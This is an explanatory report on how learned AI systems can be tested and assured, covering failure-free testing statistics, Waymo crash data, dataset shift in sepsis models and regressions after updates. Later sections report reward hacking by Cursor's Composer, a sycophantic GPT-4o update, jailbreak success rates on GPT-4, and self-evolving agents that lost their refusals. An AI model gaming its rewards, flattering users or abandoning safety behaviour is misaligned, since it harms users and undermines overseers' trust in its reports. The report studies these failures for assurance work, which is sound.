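Some researchers are more optimistic about complete understanding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of adjustable values. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network. Cammarata attributes this to the network's architecture and weak tools, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture.

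If Cammarata is right, reviewers could again use methods that depend on understanding the design. They might discover, for instance, that nothing in the camera's network responds to gloves. But they would still have no complete specification of a hand, which would put them in the first row of Salay and Czarnecki's table, where about half of the verification and testing methods remain.

### What still works

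Engineers can identify the main hazard of the blade machine without knowing how the camera works. A moving blade within reach of a hand is just as dangerous, and the injury just as severe, whether a switch, a light beam or a neural network is supposed to stop it. The FAA likewise expects aircraft designers to keep using their existing methods to set integrity levels. Khlaaf also recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding dangers that arise from how the parts of a complex system interact.

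Engineers do need to look for some additional hazards. Salay and colleagues warn that drivers may stop paying attention because they think an automated function is more capable than it is. An operator who has seen the camera stop the blade a hundred times might become careless about reaching in. ISO 26262 defines hazards in terms of malfunctions, but people can become careless while everything is working properly, so Salay and colleagues want a broader definition.

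Conventional methods are also still useful for the hardware and software around the model. Khlaaf cites an ordinary programming error that produced a "not a number" value and caused uncontrolled acceleration. Code review and conventional tests can find errors like that. On the blade machine, engineers can still measure how quickly the brake wears out and test whether the stop command always reaches the motor. They can also time the camera. If it needs 0.2 seconds to process an image, only 0.8 seconds are left for the remaining electronics and the brake, so the engineers may have to fit a stronger brake.

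## Can testing make up for a missing specification?

Engineers who can't trace a learned system's design to its requirements can still test what it does. The National Academies conclude that engineers have to rely on testing to verify such systems, because mathematical proof methods don't extend to large networks. If the camera on the blade machine has stopped the blade for thousands of hands, an operator may reasonably trust it to do so for the next one, even though nobody has specified what counts as a hand. Statisticians can calculate how many hands the camera should be tested on to justify that trust.

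### How many passes are enough?

Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, whatever happened in the other trials. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, so n trials in a row all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A camera that misses 1% of hands has a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials without a miss, so 100 passes are weak evidence. Its chance of getting through 300 trials is only 5%. In general, n passes in a row rule out a failure rate above p with confidence C when

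(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Solving for n gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. At 95% confidence, ln(1 − C) is about −3, so the tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure.

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of p would pass the test at most one time in 20. People often misread it as the probability that a system that passed is safe, which also depends on how likely the system was to be safe before the test.

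A clinic needs a manageable number of decisions, about 3,000 without a failure, to show that its skin-lesion program fails in fewer than one in 1,000.

Aircraft makers have a much harder target. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. To show that an aircraft meets this requirement, testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years with one aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met the target would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the target isn't excessive. The official requirement left out software faults. The committee responsible for the aviation software standard looked for ways to estimate the probability of software errors, found none it could trust to the level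 required, and set no numerical target.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), contains the best-known calculation of how much testing driverless cars would need. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

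Even good cars would often fail this test. Cars twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and cars ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the mileage for tests that allow failures:

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
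|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if there are no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is below the human rate, if the cars are really 20% better (80% chance of success) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Injuries need far fewer miles than deaths because they are about 70 times as common.

### What does an update cost?

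*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a claim about reliability only if they use the same version of the software. If developers release a new version every six weeks and each version needs its own 275 million miles of testing, they would need about 10,900 cars driving day and night. This assumes an average speed of 25 mph, at which each car covers 25,200 miles in six weeks.

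No company tests on that scale. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported in June that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. Google's test fleet, from which Waymo grew, drove 1.3 million miles in total between 2009 and 2015. Even at Waymo's current rate, 275 million miles would take about 16 months.

Even a small update may introduce a serious fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and that nothing limits how much worse the new fault could be. They see no other way to gain high confidence in a fix than to run the software for a long time without a failure.

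### What the calculation assumes

The 3/p rule works only if trials are independent, test cases resemble real use, the system stays the same, and testers can reliably tell a pass from a failure.

Trials are easy to miscount. The blade machine's camera records 3,000 images in 100 seconds at 30 frames a second, but if they all show the same hand over the same workbench, they amount to little more than one trial. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, account for correlation between tests with a model in which the chance of a failure depends on whether the previous run failed.

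The mix of test cases matters just as much. Suppose the camera misses one bare hand in 10,000 but one gloved hand in 20. In summer, when one hand in 1,000 is gloved, it misses about 1.5 hands in 10,000 and has a 64% chance of passing 3,000 trials. In winter, when 30% of hands are gloved, the same camera misses about 150 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the reliability of ordinary software also varies from one place to another, and that testers have no method for predicting it in one environment from tests in another.

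Testers also have to judge every result. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, note that this can make a test much slower than normal operation. A computer can often judge the results if the specification is exact, but the skin-lesion program needs a doctor to judge them, and doctors make mistakes. If the doctor overlooks half of the program's failures, 3,000 apparent passes rule out only a failure rate above one in 500. If the doctor also marks 1% of correct decisions as wrong, the test will produce about 30 false failures. Extra trials solve neither problem, and a program trained on the same doctor's past decisions may repeat the doctor's mistakes.

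People can recognise road deaths and injuries without defining a pedestrian, so testers can measure these outcomes without much of the missing specification. But collecting this evidence requires putting people at risk, so before release testers have to rely on substitutes, such as whether the car braked for everyone who stepped into the road. Someone then has to label the people in the recordings.

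Some of the assumptions can't be checked in advance. The National Academies want each learned component to have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar for the component to handle. To test a detector, engineers keep some unusual objects out of the training data and count how many it flags. For the blade machine, they might hold back every image of a prosthetic hand. The result predicts future performance only if the held-back objects are representative of the unfamiliar ones the detector will encounter, which the National Academies say nobody can test before deployment.

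The problem arises because a network learns to represent only the features it needs for its training task. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones only in other features, the detector may miss the difference. The same doubt applies to a detector that checks whether a system is still within its operational design domain, because its test cases have to represent every way the system could leave that domain.

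### Can engineers get by with fewer tests?

Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, wrote about ordinary programs, so a complete specification would not have removed the limits they found. They also examined several ways around those limits.

Engineers can test many copies at once, but for a target of one failure in 10 billion hours, Butler and Finelli calculated that 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure. Engineers can also run tests faster than real time, which works well for systems that seldom have to act. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure falls from more than a million years to 1.3 years. Flight-control software receives at least ten inputs a second, so its tests can't be sped up much this way. The skin-lesion program receives inputs slowly enough, but a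 doctor has to judge its answers and can't do that in a tenth of a second.

Testers can also fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the standard for aircraft after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd fault. Tests tend to reveal the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

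Engineers could also have separate teams write three programs and use the majority output. If each program runs once a second and fails once in a million runs, the chance that at least two fail together in a given hour is about one in 100 million, provided their failures are independent. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli can only put the chance between zero and one in 100. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Similarly, three cameras trained on the same photographs of bare hands could easily all miss a gloved hand.

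Relying less on the software is more practical. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers must get the rest of the safety from separate protection. By the 3/p rule, 30,000 successful demands are enough to support a claim of one failure in 10,000, so testers can check it. An independent light beam would similarly lower the reliability that testers must demonstrate for the blade machine's camera.

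### Carrying evidence over from an earlier version

An assessor using Bayesian methods starts with a belief held before testing and revises it as results come in. The assessor could use these methods to count experience with an old version of a system towards the approval of a new one.

Combining test results with an assessor's prior beliefs doesn't remove the need for evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an assessor starts with no useful knowledge and a program runs for t hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of running another t hours without failing. An assessor who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance that it will run a million more without failing must believe before the test that it can run for close to a million hours.

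For cars, some initial confidence is reasonable. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor objected that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage, although nobody would develop one without taking many precautions first. The contributor argued that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already have.

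*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this idea to updates. Given some initial confidence in version A, 69 million miles without a death are enough to claim with 95% confidence that it matches the human rate. The evidence that version B then needs depends on how sure the assessor is that B is no worse than A:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles that B must drive without a death |
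|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is more than twice what B would need if the assessor ignored version A and started again. The method deliberately assumes the worst case consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs, so a 20% doubt about B outweighs the evidence from all of A's miles.

An assessor therefore needs a way to become 99% sure. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a series of small, separately tested improvements can build trust in a conventional product, but only if the interactions between parts are simple and well understood. A retrained network doesn't meet that condition, since even a new random seed can change its answers. A few thousand comparison tests might show that version B isn't much worse on common cases, but they provide almost no evidence about events that happen once in 100 million miles.

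*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a method that counts a chosen fraction of the evidence from the old environment when cars move to a new one, whereas assessors often reuse all of it or discard it. An assessor still has to justify the fraction, but other people can see the assumption and challenge it.

### Simulation and staged release

In a simulator, developers can put a child behind a parked car a million times without endangering anyone. They also know exactly where the child is, which makes the results much easier to judge. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its own software for each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

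This is good evidence about those crashes, but it can't be converted into a number of real miles, because developers choose the situations and how simulated people and sensors behave. The National Academies warn that performance can change between simulation and reality. A simulator also can't contain a hazard that nobody has thought of, unless the hazard arises by chance from things the developers included.

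Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers may be unable to establish that their cars are safe before release, and suggest pilot studies along with rules that regulators revise as they learn more. A small pilot limits the harm. Even if the cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers, a pilot of a million miles would cause about 0.1 deaths on average. But because the pilot is so small, completing it without a death would rule out only death rates above about 275 times the human rate. It is more useful for measuring common outcomes, such as minor crashes.

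Later stages can produce evidence much faster. Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* asked why Kalra and Paddock had assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 owners each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Kalra and Paddock had calculated that developers would need that distance to measure a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%. But the public would have been doing the testing for those 14 years, and the cars would probably have had many updates.

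### What have driverless fleets shown?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
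| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The last row corresponds to about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The evidence on injuries was strong much earlier. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison by Kusano and colleagues that found an 80% lower injury rate after only 7.1 million miles.

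Human drivers don't report every crash, so Waymo raises the human injury figure using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. An error in that estimate could not explain a gap this wide. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are. The results apply to surface streets, not motorways, in cities with little snow. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

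The total is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it doesn't complete their test. Waymo includes deaths in its wider categories and publishes no separate comparison for them, because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result. The human death rate also changes. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and 1.09 in 2013, while *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives about 1.34 for 2022. At the 2022 rate, the failure-free test would take 224 million miles instead of 275 million. These rates are national averages that include motorways, so none is the right benchmark for city streets.

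Waymo also combines miles from many software releases, because splitting them by release would weaken the statistics. The total is good evidence that the company has been releasing safe versions, but it isn't a test of the version now on the road. Waymo relies on a separate safety assessment for each new release.

Suppose the whole fleet ran one new version for six weeks, covering 24 million miles. At Waymo's average rate, it would have about 16 injury crashes, compared with about 90 for human drivers, so six weeks would be enough to show that the version was still much safer on that measure. Human drivers would also have about five crashes with a serious injury or death, so having none would be good evidence that the version was safer on that measure too. But at the 2013 human rate, only 0.26 deaths would be expected over that distance, so having none would show very little. Waymo also couldn't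 easily tell whether the new version was somewhat worse than the old one. A version with 25% more injury crashes would have about 20 instead of 16, and chance alone often produces a difference of that size.

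## What happens to an assessment when the system or its surroundings change?

An approval describes a system as it was when somebody examined it. Worn brake pads and new motors are easy to notice. Changes that matter to a learned system are often harder to spot, and some happen without anyone touching it. Four kinds of change undermine different parts of the evidence:

| What changes | Example on the blade machine | Evidence that lapses |
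|---|---|---|
| The surroundings, while the model stays frozen | Operators start to wear gloves | The claim that the test images resemble real use, and so any forecast of errors based on them |
| The model, when developers train a new version | The builder retrains the camera's model with more photographs | All test results for the old model |
| The model, while it learns in use | Alarms that operators cancel become new training examples | Test results for each version, soon after the assessor gets them |
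| Prompts, memory, tools or data feeds, while the model stays fixed | A software update brightens every image before the model receives it | Tests of the complete system, although tests of the model alone remain correct for the old inputs |

The hazard analysis usually remains valid after a change, since a hazard such as a moving blade is as dangerous as before. It is no longer valid if the change lets the system do something new. For example, an assessor who approved a program that drafts emails hasn't considered the hazards of one that can also send them.

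### A frozen model in changing surroundings

Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter point out in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (2022) that the situations in which a system is used often differ from those in its training data, so accuracy on held-back data can be misleading. The National Academies describe a common example, in which developers train a medical imaging system at a university hospital and then install it at a hospital that treats veterans or rural patients.

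Suppose that the skin-lesion program gets 1% of common lesions wrong and 20% of rare ones. If a share r of the lesions are rare, its total error rate is

E = (1 − r) × 1% + r × 20%

Two clinics with different patients then get different results from the same program:

| Share of lesions that are rare | Errors on common lesions | Errors on rare lesions | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.20% | 1.19% |
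| 10% | 0.90% | 2.00% | 2.90% |

The model is unchanged and as accurate as before on each type of lesion, but the second clinic gets almost two and a half times as many errors. About two-thirds of those errors involve rare lesions, compared with one-sixth at the first clinic.

An assessor could have predicted the 2.9% by counting rare lesions at the second clinic, but only if they had measured the two error rates separately and not just the total of 1.19%. The prediction also assumes that those rates stay at 1% and 20%, and they may change if a familiar sign starts to mean something else.

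This happened at the University of Michigan Hospital in April 2020. The hospital was using a model from Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital had to switch the model off because it was producing spurious alerts. The pandemic had brought in different patients and changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

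In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. The sepsis model flagged 9% of patients a day three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases and 21% three weeks after. Daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients by then.

Some of the additional alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* reports that the model had already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in a University of Michigan study of nearly 30,000 patients from 2018 and 2019. Nobody therefore knows how much the pandemic reduced the model's accuracy. Nurses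 complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital paused them less than four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

Most shifts are less dramatic. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested on patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 later patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than expected from its original results. Staff would be unlikely to notice this decline unless someone was tracking the model's errors.

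Moving a system to a new place can affect its performance more than the passage of nine years. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* cites a cataract-diagnosis system that was more than 98% accurate in a pilot study but less than 89% accurate in a trial at several Chinese hospitals.

Even what counts as a correct answer can change. When US health authorities introduced new codes and payment categories for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, according to the same supplement. A model tested against those records could seem to get worse or better even though neither the model nor the patients had changed.

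### What else does retraining change?

Suppose the builder retrains the blade machine's camera because it misses gloved hands. The same adjustable values determine its response to gloved hands, bare hands and empty workbenches, so an adjustment that helps with gloves can also change its response to the other two.

A change to one part of a machine-learning system can alter the behaviour of the whole, which engineers call entanglement. Shankar and Garcia (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, recall the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything", which Sculley and colleagues drew from their experience at Google. In their example, a developer changes the default value of one input from 0 to −1, and the entire system's behaviour changes drastically. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) adds that models are sensitive to training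 settings, such as the number of layers in the network.

*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) traces entanglement to the lack of a design specification. A specification divides a product into parts with separate functions, which lets engineers limit the effects of a change to one part. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, conclude that developers must revalidate the whole system every time they retrain, because they can't analyse the effects in detail. For rare and serious failures, this can require more testing than is practical.

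The best-known early measurements of changes between versions come from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. They gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI has long since replaced:

| What Chen and colleagues measured | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on whether a number is prime | 84% | 51% |
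| Programs that ran and passed their tests exactly as GPT-4 delivered them | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that passed once the researchers had removed any surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
| Direct answers to questions that GPT-4 should have refused | 21% | 5% |
| Direct answers to the same questions inside a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around refusals | 78% | 31% |

The June version was safer and wrote better programs, but it was less likely to follow instructions about format and tended to ignore requests to reason step by step. Its answers about prime numbers averaged 4 characters, down from 638. Chen and colleagues suspected that many of the changes occurred because the model had become less likely to follow instructions. They didn't know what OpenAI had altered, so they couldn't establish that the improvements had caused the losses.

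The first version of the study tested only prime numbers, on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. In reply, AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* tested 500 numbers that were not prime and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime". It argued that GPT-4 had been equally bad at the task all along, and that its behaviour had changed but its ability had not. It also objected that the study had counted programs as failures merely because the June version put formatting marks around them.

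Chen and colleagues then added 500 non-primes and checked the programs without the marks, which produced the figures in the table. The March version recognised about 70% of the non-primes in the new sample, so it was doing more than guessing "prime". The difference may be because the critics had left out numbers with small factors, which are the easiest to recognise as non-prime.

Neither side disputed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, and an assessor approves a system's behaviour. If a company had fed GPT-4's programs straight into other software, its success rate would have fallen from 52% to 10%, even though the programs themselves were improving. The critics similarly argued that a change in behaviour can break a product even when the model keeps all its abilities.

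Retraining can also remove a behaviour that nobody meant to change. Researchers call this forgetting, and it happens when training for one task overwrites parameters that another task depended on. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains itself on tasks chosen from its recent failures. At first it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. After training itself to use a computer better, it carried out harmful instructions and clicked on the phishing sites. A test of its computer skills would have detected the improvement but not the unsafe behaviour.

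### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to limit the harm, and the next day began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

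OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before release in unusual detail. Automated tests covered mathematics, programming, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests focused on malicious users but also covered high-stakes conversations about topics such as suicide and health. Expert staff talked with the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different people and compares their reactions.

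The automated tests looked good and the users liked the update. Some experts thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. None of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests.

OpenAI had already discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave. But an assessor who tried to trace that requirement to a test would have found none.

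The update also made the A/B test less informative. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B test relied partly on the same ratings, so a version trained to earn high ratings was likely to do well whether or not its advice was good.

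OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. This is another example of entanglement, so a developer can't approve an update by adding up the results for its parts. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results are good.

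### Systems that learn in use

A system that learns in use can create a feedback loop, in which its outputs shape the data it is next trained on. Suppose that of 100 hospital patients with similar symptoms, 40 would develop sepsis without early treatment. The model raises an alert for all 100, doctors treat them, and only 10 develop it. The hospital's records are accurate, but they reflect the treatment that the alerts prompted. If the hospital retrains the model on these records without accounting for that treatment, the new version will estimate the risk at 10%. If it raises alerts only above 20%, it will raise none for the next 100 such patients, and 40 of them may develop sepsis.

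Shao and colleagues tested a more direct loop with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a language model invents programming problems and trains on its own attempts to solve them. They ran it for 200 steps on two models and measured responses to harmful requests every 10 steps. The share of safe responses tended to fall as training went on, even though nobody had supplied harmful examples. Developers who curate their own training data can add safety examples to counteract such a decline, but they have much less control over data that the model generates.

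Some companies now retrain models on live use within hours. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the software company Cursor updates Composer, a model that writes and edits programs. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from customers' sessions, turns customers' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model and runs a set of tests. If there are no significant regressions, customers get the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

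Strictly speaking, Composer is a rapid series of learned systems. But with a new version every five hours, a six-week assessment would be about 200 versions out of date when it was finished. The assessor could still examine the updating process, including which tests a version must pass, who can stop a release and how quickly Cursor can restore an older version. This evidence would support a claim about how Cursor makes versions, but only indirectly support a claim about the version in use.

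Cursor compared versions of Composer in an A/B test and found that its edits became 2.28% more likely to remain in the customer's program, while dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. But during training, Composer also learned to exploit weaknesses in the rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer sent an invalid command to a tool, so Composer received no penalty for them. It began to send broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. At another point it began asking customers questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed from its monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

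Jackson and colleagues argue that real customers trying to get work done will soon catch a model using such tricks. This is plausible for programs, which either work or don't, but less convincing for personal advice, where people may reward answers that harm them, as the GPT-4o update suggests.

### New instructions and data for the same model

A chatbot or an AI agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, combines a model with a system prompt, the developers' standing instructions for every conversation. The developers may also connect the model to memory, tools and outside data. A change to any of these can alter the system's behaviour even if the model stays the same.

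In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. A software update had accidentally restored old instructions, which remained active for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI said the underlying model was not the cause, JNS reported. Even a flawless assessment of the model alone would therefore have missed the fault.

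Smaller changes can take weeks to find. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that Anthropic made to its programming agent, Claude Code, in March and April 2026. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent respond faster. It also introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Finally, it instructed the agent to keep the text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more detail. Users complained that the agent had become forgetful and less intelligent.

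The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The new instruction passed several weeks of testing. A 3% drop in performance showed up only after the complaints, on one test in a broader set. Many staff had been using different builds of the product from the public one (InfoQ, 2026), so they were in effect testing a different system.

Data feeds can also change unnoticed. Finlayson and colleagues cite a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. Its accuracy fell suddenly when the hospital replaced its data-management software, because the new program recorded the same measurements slightly differently. The researchers then modified the input data so that the model worked with both programs.

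Memory is harder to assess because it differs for every user. Many chatbots store short notes about a person and add them to the instructions for each new conversation. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models such notes, followed by questions with objective answers. The notes led the median model to agree unduly with the user's beliefs in 97% of test cases. In separate cases where the notes were irrelevant to the question, they distorted 53% of its answers. Ordinary users would see far fewer failures, because the researchers used a search program to find combinations of notes and questions that caused trouble. But developers who test a model with an empty memory would not find these failures.

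How a product stores its notes also matters. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested three memory systems with five families of models, using conversations in which users expressed plausible misconceptions. The rate of sycophancy was up to 40% higher with a memory system than when the model received the conversation directly, probably because the memory systems saved short extracts of what users had said, including their mistakes, and left out the context that corrected them. The researchers greatly reduced the problem by changing the memory system.

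An agent's memory of its own work can also create a feedback loop. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) explains that the agent stores actions that earned good ratings and retrieves them for similar tasks, so what worked in particular conditions becomes a general habit. Shao and colleagues measured the effect in a programming agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through three rounds of ordinary tasks and saved summaries of its strategies. Before the tasks, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful programs. With the summaries available, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced a harmful program rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights did not change, so an assessor who checked only the model file for changes would have found none.

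### Is it safer to freeze everything?

A developer could rule out many of these failures by freezing the model, the instructions and the memory on the day of approval. But the surroundings would keep changing, and any existing faults would remain. If OpenAI had kept the March 2023 version of GPT-4, it would still have been running a model that answered 78% of the forbidden questions when someone used the jailbreak. A permanent freeze would also rule out retraining or recalibration, which Finlayson and colleagues list as a remedy for most of the changes that hospitals should expect, from new scanners to new treatments. It would prevent the National Academies' outer loop of retraining for new kinds of object as well.

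Newer models can also find faults that older ones miss. While investigating Claude Code, Anthropic gave two of its models the code change that had introduced the deletion bug, along with the surrounding code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not.

Whether an update makes a system safer can depend on where people use it. Suppose developers retrain the skin-lesion program with more rare lesions, which cuts its error rate on them from 20% to 8% but raises its error rate on common lesions from 1% to 1.2%. At the clinic where 10% of lesions are rare, the total error rate falls from 2.9% to 1.88%. Where only 1% are rare, it rises from 1.19% to 1.27%. Patients there might still prefer the update if the rare lesions are the deadly ones.

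Each clinic could compare the versions on its own patients before switching. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that hospitals first run a model silently at a new site, so that staff can check its predictions before any doctor acts on them. A clinic could test an update the same way while still using the old version. It would need enough patients with confirmed diagnoses to detect a difference in accuracy, and collecting enough cases of the rare lesions might take years.

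## How do poor requirements at the start add to the risk?

A clinic that compares two versions of its skin-lesion program on confirmed diagnoses knows what it wants the program to do. Many developers start with only a manager's request and a store of old records, and have to decide which entry in the records stands for what the manager wants.

Requirements gathering means finding out from users, affected people and experts what a system is for, where people will use it and what it must avoid. If developers do this badly for an ordinary program, somebody may still notice the mistake in the specification or during a test, but with a learned system the test can contain the same mistake.

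### From the purpose to the test

Suppose the clinic's managers ask for a program that finds urgent lesions, meaning those that will harm the patient unless a doctor treats them soon. To train a model, the developers need an answer for every old photograph, but the clinic has no record of which lesions would have done harm. It does record which patients the reception staff booked as urgent, so the developers make that the prediction target, the thing the model learns to predict, and use the bookings as labels. Nobody tells the developers that for years the staff booked every lesion wider than 6 mm as urgent and nearly all others as routine.

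The developers rightly hold back some of the photographs for the test, but the labels on those photographs come from the same bookings. A model that has learned to measure width will therefore score very well, while one that recognised a dangerous lesion 4 mm wide would lose a mark. The developers have verified the model against its labels, but they will find the mistake only if they also validate the labels by checking whether those labels serve the clinic's purpose.

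A good score can hide a large gap. Suppose the bookings match the real need in 80% of cases, and the model matches the bookings in 95%. Every answer is yes or no, so the model is right whenever it disagrees with a wrong label. If the two kinds of error are independent, 1,000 lesions divide up like this:

| | Model agrees with the label | Model disagrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Label is right (800 lesions) | 760 right answers | 40 wrong answers |
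| Label is wrong (200 lesions) | 190 wrong answers | 10 right answers |

The model meets the need for 770 lesions, or 77%, while its test reports 95%. In general, if a share *l* of the labels match the need and the model matches a share *m* of the labels, the model meets the need in a share

a = l × m + (1 − l) × (1 − m)

Developers who work on the model alone can gain at most three percentage points, because even a model that matched every label would meet the need in only 80% of cases. If they raise *m* from 95% to 99%, *a* rises to 79.4%. If they leave *m* at 95% and improve the labels until 90% match the need, *a* rises to 86%. But the test score is 95% both before and after the labels improve, so it gives developers no reason to improve them.

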